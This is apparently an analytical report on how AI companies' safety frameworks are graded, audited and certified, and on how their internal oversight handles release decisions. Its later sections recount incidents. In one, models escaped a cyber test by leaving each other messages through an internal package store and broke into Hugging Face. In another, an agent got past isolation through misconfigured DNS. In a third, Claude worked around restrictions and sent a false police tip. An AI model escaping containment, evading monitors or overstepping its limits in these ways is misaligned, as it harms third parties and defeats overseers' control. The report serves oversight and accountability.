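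The institute concludes that the frameworks "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". "Sometimes" understates the problem with thresholds, because the index elsewhere describes them as rarely quantitative, and no company scored above 25% on numerical capability thresholds in the SaferAI study.

The finding on audits varies by company. The panel found no internal or external audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's framework and no audit body in xAI's, while the institute told Meta to set up auditing for its framework. It credited Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits. The SaferAI scores differ similarly. G42 scored 90% and Anthropic 75% for external audits, while Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% each. Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit.

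The two studies judged OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group differently. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having the group advise management, while the institute's panel criticised OpenAI because its leadership can overrule the group. Both judgements are fair, because a committee can give excellent advice without having the power to stop a release.

The panel's harshest criticism was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promises to pause. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic had already given its reasons when it rewrote its policy in February, chiefly that a careful company gains little by stopping alone. GovAI also thinks that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. The five companies that answered the survey did so before the panel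 graded them.

The index's overall grades are a poor guide to the frameworks because they also cover military work, performance on safety benchmarks and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now, which is more a policy position than a safety practice. The grades can also be confusing to quote, since OpenAI's overall score of 2.28 appears as a C in the index's table and a C+ in its text.

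### Why the rankings differ

Both studies rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among the five companies they both cover. The panel did its own grading, but SaferAI supplied the institute with its indicators and underlying evidence, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the studies were fully independent.

The studies rank Meta and Google DeepMind differently. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead, while the institute's panel put Google DeepMind ahead by a third of a letter grade. Different weights alone could explain this. Meta scored higher on identification, analysis and governance, but Google DeepMind led by seven points on treatment. If treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other three groups for 20% each, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. The panel's reviewers could choose such weights, and they praised how Google DeepMind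 ties its security levels to its capability thresholds.

The two studies also graded different texts. Google DeepMind issued a new version in April 2026, between the two assessments, and the institute also counts Meta among the companies that had published fuller frameworks. The institute listed Google DeepMind's added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use as progress, whereas SaferAI took points off because the company's revisions had made its framework less precise.

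Anthropic's first place is insecure because its 34% score is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026. The old version scored 50% for its promise to pause if safeguards proved inadequate. If the new version scored zero on that criterion and the same on all others, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points and fall behind OpenAI. The new version might gain points on other criteria, so only a new assessment could settle the order.

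A company's score can depend more on the choice of criteria than on what the company writes. In 2023, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *AI Safety Policies* gave OpenAI 74% for following the British government's list of best practices. OpenAI lost points because it had not yet published a safety framework, but the list covered many other subjects and the graders thought its safety research was excellent. After publishing two frameworks, OpenAI scored 33% in the SaferAI study.

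Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, use another set of criteria, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). The group had tried out earlier guidance on GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, according to Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*. It rated steps such as independent audits and scaling up a model in increments. An April 2026 Berkeley assessment of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta found varying alignment with high-priority practices and called for better documentation and controls, including after release, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026).

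### Whether other graders would agree

A score is only useful if another careful reader would give roughly the same one. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree, correcting for the agreement expected if they had guessed.

Here is an invented example. Two raters each judge whether 50 clauses in a framework meet a standard. They agree on 40 clauses, or 80%, and each marks 60% of the clauses as met. If they had marked clauses at random at that rate, both would have said "met" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and "not met" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). They would have agreed on 52% by chance. Kappa compares the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

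(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.28 / 0.48 ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Statisticians often call 0.58 moderate.

Both raters in this example would publish the same total, 60%, although they disagreed about ten clauses, because each marked five clauses as "met" that the other rejected. This disagreement matters a great deal to a company deciding which clause to rewrite or an auditor deciding which promise to check, though it might not matter to someone who only wants to rank companies.

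Neither of the two main studies reports kappa or any similar measure of agreement between raters. In the SaferAI study, one researcher scored identification, analysis and treatment, and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the scores, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This process probably caught many mistakes, but it doesn't show how much independent raters would have disagreed. It is also unclear whether governance has the highest scores because companies write about it better or because a different person graded it.

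Outsiders can't tell how closely reviewers for the institute's index agreed, because their individual grades are confidential. A B- could come from several reviewers who all chose B-, or from one who chose A- and another who chose C-.

Frameworks that SaferAI scored more than once offer some indirect evidence of how consistent the scores are. The Future of Life Institute used an earlier set of SaferAI's scores in July 2025. Its *Risk Identification* (2025) gave Meta 33%, and the later study by Stelling and colleagues gave it 23%. Meta's risk analysis score fell from 36% in the institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) to 27%. OpenAI's score rose five points for risk identification and fell six for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues list only xAI and Google DeepMind as having changed their frameworks during the analysis, so these shifts probably came from the criteria or the graders.

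Small changes in the wording of the criteria explain some of this. In July, one criterion required a company to define its acceptable level of risk for "most" risks, and the later version required this for "all" risks. xAI's score for setting an acceptable level of risk fell from 57% to 13%, though it had also rewritten its framework between the two assessments.

The December study's scores also changed between versions. Meta led on risk analysis in the first version, with 30% to OpenAI's 25%, but OpenAI led in the revised version, with 28% to Meta's 27%. The overall totals changed by no more than a point. One can therefore reasonably conclude that Anthropic's 2025 framework was better than Cohere's, but not that Meta's was better than Google DeepMind's.

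### Good promises and good conduct

These scores measure what companies promise, so a company can score well for a promise it has a poor record of keeping. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests and limits, despite having promised in its framework to share test results. SaferAI's researchers later gave xAI's August framework 75% for public reporting of risks, and no company scored higher, though the researchers cite the Grok 4 case as a warning.

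A score can also understate what a company does in practice. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance, partly because its framework no longer names the councils that review its decisions, though those councils may still meet. Stelling and colleagues reply that companies have little reason to keep harmless plans secret, and that a safety team without enough influence to shape a public commitment may also have too little to shape the company's decisions.

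The institute's grades for risk assessment allow a rough comparison between what companies commit to and what they do. Google DeepMind did slightly better on its testing than on its framework, while Anthropic, Meta and xAI did slightly worse. The grading is still far from an audit, because the institute relies on what companies disclose and has to assume that their official reports are true.

The survey revealed at least one fact that grading a framework could not. OpenAI disclosed that outside testers finished testing a model only "after some period of broad internal use".

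Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had already complained of a persistent gap between published frameworks and actual practice. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring could widen this gap if companies respond by improving only their written promises. G42, for example, earned its 90% for promising an annual outside audit, and the score did not depend on whether any audit took place.

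## What existing security and management certificates show

AI companies already pay outside auditors for regular checks, but these cover information security (ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2) and how an organisation manages AI (ISO/IEC 42001), not safety frameworks. None of the three requires an auditor to check whether Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, though a reader could infer that such a check has taken place when Anthropic describes its certifications as "independent validation of our risk frameworks".

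### What each audit examines

**ISO/IEC 27001** covers the policies, staff and procedures an organisation uses to protect its information. The organisation lists its security risks, decides how to treat each one, and records which of the standard's 93 controls it uses and why it leaves out the rest. An auditor reads these documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the system works as described. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. The certificate gives the scope and dates but usually no detail about what the auditor found.

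**SOC 2** is a report by a licensed accountant, although companies often display it beside their certificates. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the five subjects a SOC 2 report can cover: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the company's controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

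A Type 2 report is the most informative of these documents because the accountant describes each test and any failures she found before giving her opinion. The company writes the description of the system under review, and may have to revise it under the guidance in EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its trust services criteria*. Companies normally show the full report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

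**ISO/IEC 42001**, published in 2023, applies the approach of ISO/IEC 27001 to AI. The company decides which AI systems to include, assesses their risks and their effects on people, and chooses controls from a list of 38. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor first reviews the documents and the design of the management system, then checks how well it works in practice. This certificate also lasts three years, with annual checks.

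OpenAI and Anthropic list all three on their own sites:

| Audit | Period covered | What the auditor produces | OpenAI's *Security & privacy* | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Three years, with yearly checks | A short certificate | API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu | Commercial products |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Usually three to twelve months | A detailed report with an opinion | API and ChatGPT business products | Commercial products |
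| ISO/IEC 42001 | Three years, with yearly checks | A short certificate | Consumer and business products and models | Commercial products |

OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers four of the five possible subjects. It omits processing integrity, which concerns whether a system's output is complete and accurate. The omission is understandable for a product that sometimes gives wrong answers, but it also shows how much control the company has over what is examined.

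### Who checks the auditors

ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone. Certification bodies issue the certificates, and accreditation bodies check the certification bodies. The main accreditation bodies include ANAB in the United States, UKAS in the United Kingdom and RvA in the Netherlands. All three have accredited BSI, a British certification body, for ISO/IEC 42001.

Accreditation bodies have their own standard for this work, *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*. iTeh describes it as adding requirements, on matters such as competence and impartiality, for organisations that certify AI management systems, beyond the general rules for certifiers. ANAB granted its first ISO/IEC 42001 accreditation only in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that ANAB accredited in May 2025.

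SOC 2 works differently. US states license the accountants, and the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), their professional body, sets the standards they follow.

Both arrangements make it harder for an incompetent auditor to stay in business, but neither stops a company from choosing a narrow audit scope, and the company also chooses and pays the auditor. Accrediting auditors of frontier safety would have the same problem, because even an excellent auditor can only report on what she was hired to examine.

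Companies also use certification terms loosely. OpenAI lists its certificates under the heading "Our accreditations", although that term properly applies to the auditor. One entry, from the Cloud Security Alliance, is a self-assessment, as its badge states.

### What the scope leaves out

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows that a company can set the scope of its audits product by product. It lists eight business products and three audit programmes: SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard. Six are in scope for all three programmes, but ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are in scope for only two. The table lists more products under ISO/IEC 27001 than OpenAI's security page, which lists three, so a careful customer would ask for the certificate itself.

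Anthropic's audits have a similar focus. The Texas state document *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (TX-RAMP, 2026) describes Claude for Enterprise as running inside the production environment that Anthropic's SOC 2 auditor assessed.

This focus makes sense for customers, who mainly want to know whether their data is safe. But safety frameworks also cover models that nobody outside the company can use yet. When OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test this year, they compromised parts of its research infrastructure, which is not among the products in OpenAI's table. An accountant could have given an accurate and favourable opinion on ChatGPT Enterprise while the research systems had serious weaknesses.

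The same gap can affect the protection of model weights. Controls on a production system help protect the copies of the weights that run there, but other copies may exist elsewhere. A speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security* said developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected them to move the weights into data centres.

A wider scope alone would not solve the problem, because the auditor would still be using the wrong criteria. A SOC 2 accountant might check that somebody approved each change to a production system, but her criteria do not require her to check whether OpenAI followed its rule on halting development of Critical models such as Astra.

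Her work could still help a compliance auditor. If she found that staff could alter approval records without leaving a trace, the compliance auditor should trust the date on a release decision much less. The compliance auditor could spend more time on what the records contain if she found that they were secure.

### Whether a company with a weak threshold could be certified

ISO/IEC 42001 is the closest of the three to a safety framework because it deals with the risks of AI itself. If a company decides that a model crosses its biological threshold only when it can guide a complete beginner through every step of making and spreading a pandemic virus, the threshold is weak, because a model could give a trained biologist the one step she was missing and still fall far short of it.

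The relevant clause, 6.1.2 on risk assessment, requires the company to identify the risks of its AI systems, judge how likely and serious they are, and compare the results with its own criteria for acceptable risk. The method must give consistent results when staff repeat it, and they must keep records.

The company could write its weak threshold into its criteria, run the same tests on every model, have two teams score the results and record that every model was acceptable. An auditor would then have good evidence that the company had met the clause.

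Other parts of the standard could make this harder. The guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026) notes that clause 6.1.4 requires an impact assessment. If the company's staff wrote in that assessment that a model could help trained biologists cause great harm, the auditor could ask why the risk assessment ignored the danger. The auditor could also challenge a company that raised its threshold just after a model crossed it, because the old and new results would no longer be comparable.

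The standard lets the company decide what level of risk is acceptable, so the company could probably satisfy an auditor with a written justification. An audit would catch a developer that had no method or ignored its own, but probably not one that carefully applied a bad method.

The standard also requires an internal audit of the management system. OpenAI maintains an ISO/IEC 42001 system but scored zero for internal audit in the SaferAI study. These facts are compatible because the study scored only the commitments in OpenAI's safety framework, and an internal audit of the AI management system need not cover that framework.

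### RAND's five security levels

Certificates show that a company manages security in an orderly way, but not which attackers it could keep out. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues addressed that question for model weights in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research institute. Its five security levels each assume a stronger attacker:

| Level | The attacker that the defences should probably stop |
|---|---|
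| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack the weights and estimates which attackers could use each one. Irregular's chief executive helped write the report. The levels come with preliminary benchmarks for the defences. This is more useful than a promise of "best practice" security because it gives an auditor a specific attacker to consider.

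Google DeepMind's framework uses RAND's scale for its recommended security levels. For its cyber threshold, it recommends level 3 defences, which protect against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Anthropic developed its own levels. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, but ASL-3 has excluded sophisticated insiders since version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Treating the two as equivalent because of their similar names would miss one of the most likely routes for a theft.

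OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists of certificates include no RAND level, and neither an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate nor a SOC 2 report assigns one. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk warned that her own estimate was "not publicly stated anywhere". A developer's claim to have reached a level is only its own judgement unless the developer can point to an outside assessor's published finding.

An outside body would also find the higher levels hard to confirm. It could hire skilled hackers to try to steal a harmless file that the company guarded like model weights. A successful theft would disprove the company's claim, but a failed attempt might only mean that the hackers were less capable than the attacker the level assumes. Such a test could give fairly good evidence about level 2 or 3, but no private team could fully imitate a major intelligence agency with years to prepare.

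A first version of a standard for security level 5 covers measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as building facilities and buying hardware. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach the level, which suggests he does not think companies will get there soon by themselves.

Protecting the weights also doesn't protect the methods used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the five levels to these methods and identifies 44 ways to attack them. An employee could reveal a training method in a short conversation, so a company that protects its weights very well might still lose much of what makes them valuable.

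### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1 is a newer certification for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six areas. The controls cover problems that SOC 2 was not designed for, such as an agent taking unauthorised actions or obeying malicious instructions hidden in its input.

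AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, while a separate auditor examines the company's policies and controls. Schellman became the first such auditor in February (Schellman, 2026). AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter between annual audits. This is clearly better than yearly testing, because a company may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. But the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results.

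Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reported on 19 October that AICPA and AIUC were working together. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, explains that the offering pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, so a buyer can get both an accountant's opinion on the company's general controls and technical tests of its agents. Desai calls this promising but warns that better methods can't make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence. Her firm sells these audits, so she benefits from demand for them, though her warning applies to her own firm too.

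The two partners describe their offering as a review of business risk. It overlaps with the safety frameworks on risks such as an agent escaping its limits or helping with a cyberattack, but a framework also has to cover harm to people who never bought the product.

AIUC-1 has a "society" section on catastrophic harm. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises the section's requirements as "implement or document guardrails" against cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy requirements in this area, so a buyer should ask whether anyone tested the guardrails.

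The company seeking the certificate also decides what counts as an agent and which one to submit. It could certify a customer service agent and leave out a more powerful one that its own researchers use.

A more serious weakness is that one company, AIUC, writes the requirements, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because their company would lose money if a certified agent caused damage.

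That is a good argument for ordinary losses, such as an agent issuing thousands of mistaken refunds. It is much weaker for the disasters that safety frameworks are meant to prevent, because an insurer's payout is limited and the public would bear most of the loss.

KPMG had one of its AI systems certified this year and names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as other certificate holders. These companies are known for products that businesses use, and none is among the twelve developers whose safety frameworks SaferAI scored.

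### Formal standards now in drafting

European standards bodies are writing standards for the AI Act, mainly for its rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) presents the standards as help with those rules. Frontier developers have separate duties to manage systemic risk, and they can still rely on the Code of Practice to meet them.

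Work on standards for the EU AI Act has been slow. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC adopted a quality management standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

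According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an adopted standard has its full legal effect, including the presumption of compliance, only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard that developers already use, is general. A bank that uses AI to detect fraud can apply it just as a frontier developer can. It sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A frontier standard would need at least to set those thresholds and specify what a company must do when a model crosses one.

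AICPA is also updating the SOC 2 criteria. Umesh reports that the draft adds points on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation and data poisoning (corrupting a model through its training data). AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If it approves the new criteria, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, but companies may adopt them earlier.

The Illinois audit duty begins one day later. Accountants who want that work will then have current criteria for checking whether a developer protects its training data and monitors its models. They will need criteria from another source to check whether the developer tested a model for biological risks on time, or whether the right people approved its release.

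## How companies check their own compliance

Most checks on whether a developer follows its safety framework happen inside the company. An outside auditor sees only a sample of decisions, often months later, and depends on what the staff wrote down at the time. The usual model for internal checking has three lines of defence, and the White House accord resembles it.

### The three lines of defence

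The first line is the team doing the work, which at an AI company means the researchers who train a model, test it and build its safeguards. They know the model best, but they also want to finish it.

The second line is a separate risk function that sets the rules, questions the first team's results and can delay a decision. Its staff should not report to the person whose launch they are reviewing.

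The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board. Internal auditors check whether the other two groups did their jobs, rather than deciding whether a model is safe. For example, they might pick ten releases at random and look for a dated approval for each.

Suppose a framework requires biological tests before every release, and a team forgets to run them. The risk function should refuse to approve the release without the results. If it approves the release anyway, internal audit should later find the gap and tell the board. These checks don't work if the same people fill two of the three roles.

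### Who can stop a release

The companies' documents say a fair amount about who makes decisions but much less about internal audit.

| Company | Separate risk function | Check on compliance | Who decides on a release | Who is above them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Outside review of procedure, about once a year | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, which must approve some decisions |
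| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Legal and compliance reviews | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Google DeepMind | Not named in the current framework | Yearly review, partly on compliance | An unnamed "governance function" | Not stated |
| Meta (February 2025 framework) | Reviewers from several fields, as needed | None described | A leadership team | Not stated |

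Meta has since published a fuller framework, but in July the Future of Life Institute was still telling the company to set up auditing for it.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend approving a release, strengthening protections, or running more tests, but leadership can overrule it. The board can reverse leadership's decision only if it learns of the problem in time.

OpenAI also promises "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" in its Frontier Governance Framework. These reviews belong to the second line, since the framework does not say the reviewers report to the board. If OpenAI finds it has not followed the EU's Code, it must write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. The board of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees this work in Europe, so an auditor would need the minutes of two boards.

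Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more power than OpenAI's advisers but is more involved in the work. The officer helps decide on releases, so they cannot be an independent check on those decisions. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, who surely understood the models but was also one of the people responsible for building them.

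A group named in a framework may also change without outsiders knowing. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. An auditor could probably settle this by comparing staff lists from June and August with the names on recent test reports.

### One release decision, from test to sign-off

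Astra, the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity, illustrates the records a release decision should leave. The dates of the first two steps are public. The other steps are those that OpenAI's two frameworks require.

1. **Test result.** On 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. The records are the test results and the experts' assessments.
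2. **Threshold decision.** OpenAI ran more tests and announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. The record is a capabilities report, with the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion.
3. **Review of safeguards.** The group considers whether the safeguards reduce the risk enough. This leaves a safeguards report and a written recommendation.
4. **Acceptance of the remaining risk.** OpenAI must document why the risk is acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.
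5. **Sign-off.** Leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. An auditor would want a dated decision with a name on it.
6. **Publication and oversight.** OpenAI publishes the main results in a system card, its public report on a model, and sends a fuller report to the EU's AI Office. The board committee's minutes should show what it reviewed.

OpenAI has promised to halt development of Critical models. The Frontier Governance Framework says that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. By that practice, the promise applied to Astra from 6 August, more than three weeks before the formal announcement.

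OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). The training logs would show whether Astra's own training continued after 6 August.

The fourth record may be the most useful later. If OpenAI accepted a risk because it believed it was monitoring every use of a model, and then found a use it was not monitoring, it should reopen the decision.

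### OpenAI's reviews between research, staff use and release

Safety frameworks have concentrated on release to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, adds an earlier checkpoint. A model must pass one safety review before employees can use it in their daily work and another before it goes to customers. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. 日本時事新聞 sets out the stages:

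| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | What OpenAI checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems without internet access | Isolation and monitoring | Whether the model behaves as intended and is easy to monitor |
| Staff use | The internet, Slack, source code and internal systems | The model's own alignment, filters and monitoring | More safety tests, alerts from staff use and, for the most capable models, outside tests |
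| Public release | Customers' tasks and tools | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse | Not applicable |

The first review deserves as much attention as the second, because a model in staff use can reach the systems OpenAI uses to build its products. OpenAI calls the move to staff use a large change in risk. If the evidence is too weak, the company may stop training or hold back a release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" examine the decision at each stage, so an auditor would have to find out who examined any decisions the group did not.

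OpenAI also wants a safety case before the model reaches staff. Its 28 September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model is trained by rewarding successful attempts. The paper calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings hard-to-predict behaviour. OpenAI is still writing the rules, so for now an auditor can check whether a document exists but not whether it meets a fixed standard.

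A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot reach the internet during training". The company then gives its evidence: it has several barriers, its strongest models failed to break them, and a monitor watches for escapes. Writing this down makes each assumption visible, so a reviewer can challenge the weakest one.

One such assumption failed on 20 September. An agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a badly configured DNS service, which translates internet names into addresses. A monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers.

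The monitor did well, but the response looks slow by OpenAI's own rules. In August, the company said that after the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they could show the alert was false. OpenAI's examples of severe alerts include violations of a critical security boundary, which seems to describe this case. The company may have classified the alert differently, and its log should include the classification. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a person ordering it.

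### What OpenAI's checks missed before the Hugging Face breach

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The models were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether they can find and exploit software flaws. They used Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, to leave one another messages and reach the internet. OpenAI's technical report shows that the company had several chances to notice:

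| Date | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how important this was |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents probing the network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
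| 4–5 July | Artifactory crashed, and responders found an unauthorised user and signs of administrator-level access | OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back online and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the break-in |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a breach | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
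| 19–20 July | A tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its models to the breach |

The people closest to the work saw the problem first, but those with authority to act did not understand it in time. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

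On 26 August, OpenAI published two accounts that judge the early signs differently. In the technical report, it says that some of them "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it says that they "should have". The second wording implies that staff fell short of some standard, and an auditor would want to know which standard.

Employees have also described weaknesses to reporters. According to The Decoder, one employee told TIME that models had broken out of test environments before and that OpenAI could not patch every flaw. Four people told Reuters that models under evaluation ran on a system that OpenAI did not monitor by default, which OpenAI's own account supports. These interviews suggest that staff knew of the general problem, but they do not show that a particular manager received a warning and ignored it.

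It is hard to find a clause in the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI clearly broke. The framework mainly covers models that OpenAI has deployed, and the main model in the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The framework also says that OpenAI runs models in isolated environments with restricted internet access by default, and OpenAI did have such an environment, though the models got out of it.

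OpenAI's promise to escalate possible safety incidents "as appropriate" under its internal incident plan might still apply. If the plan required the team that saw the message board in May to tell senior safety staff, somebody may have broken it. The plan is not public. To check this, an auditor would need the version in force at the time and the team's messages.

An auditor should also ask whether the prototype had reached the Critical level. The prototype found unknown flaws and exploited them in another company's production systems without human direction, which resembles OpenAI's description of that level. If it qualified, OpenAI should have had Critical safeguards in place during its development. OpenAI could reply that the description requires success against many well-defended systems, and that these agents helped one another. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model six weeks later,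 so it evidently had not classified the prototype as Critical.

### What Anthropic found in its own tests

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported a similar but smaller failure. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

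Anthropic's later assessment calls the models' actions misaligned but narrow. Each case involved a single copy of Claude, which kept working on its assigned exercise and did not hide what it had done. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Mythos 5 still attacked it. This weakens the explanation that the model attacked because it thought it was in a simulation.

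Anthropic then searched the records of its recent tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the search found several badly configured test environments, but no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own isolation tools to reach forbidden outside systems. The company also built a filter that blocks an escape attempt before it runs and alerts a person.

A search for escapes can miss a model that misuses internet access it already has. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

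In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune and The Business Times covered the case, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their criticism was fair, because a false lead in a murder case can waste detectives' time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does not appear to cover either failure. None of its four capability thresholds depends on whether a test environment is online, and one false tip is far less serious than the harms that count as catastrophic under the policy. California's 15-day reporting deadline would not apply to the tip either, because it covers only critical safety incidents.

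A company that reports only breaches of its framework would leave out some of the incidents the public most needs to know about, such as the false tip, which reached a real police force without breaking any obvious rule. Its reports would still include lapses like Anthropic's three-day delay in 2024, which broke Anthropic's policy but probably hurt nobody.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reports that the model had reached the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before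 the release.

The Midas Project reads the framework as requiring those safeguards for any model with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that it needs them only when a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. Fortune reports that OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

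The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, because OpenAI's adds a second condition that readers would expect the rule itself to state. But OpenAI may have intended that condition from the start. To check, an auditor could look for drafts of the 2025 framework or records of earlier release decisions that used the same reading. If the condition first appeared in this model's safety report, OpenAI's reading would look much more like a change to the rule than an explanation of it. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish and justify such a change.

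No ruling or penalty had been reported by early December 2026. A similar complaint would be harder to bring today because the Frontier Governance Framework, which is now the relevant document under SB 53, commits the developer only to "appropriate" safeguards and omits the disputed rule.

xAI's broken promise over Grok 4 was a simpler case. Anyone could see that the model card was missing, whereas the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex depends on internal safeguards and on what a sentence meant.

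### What employees can report

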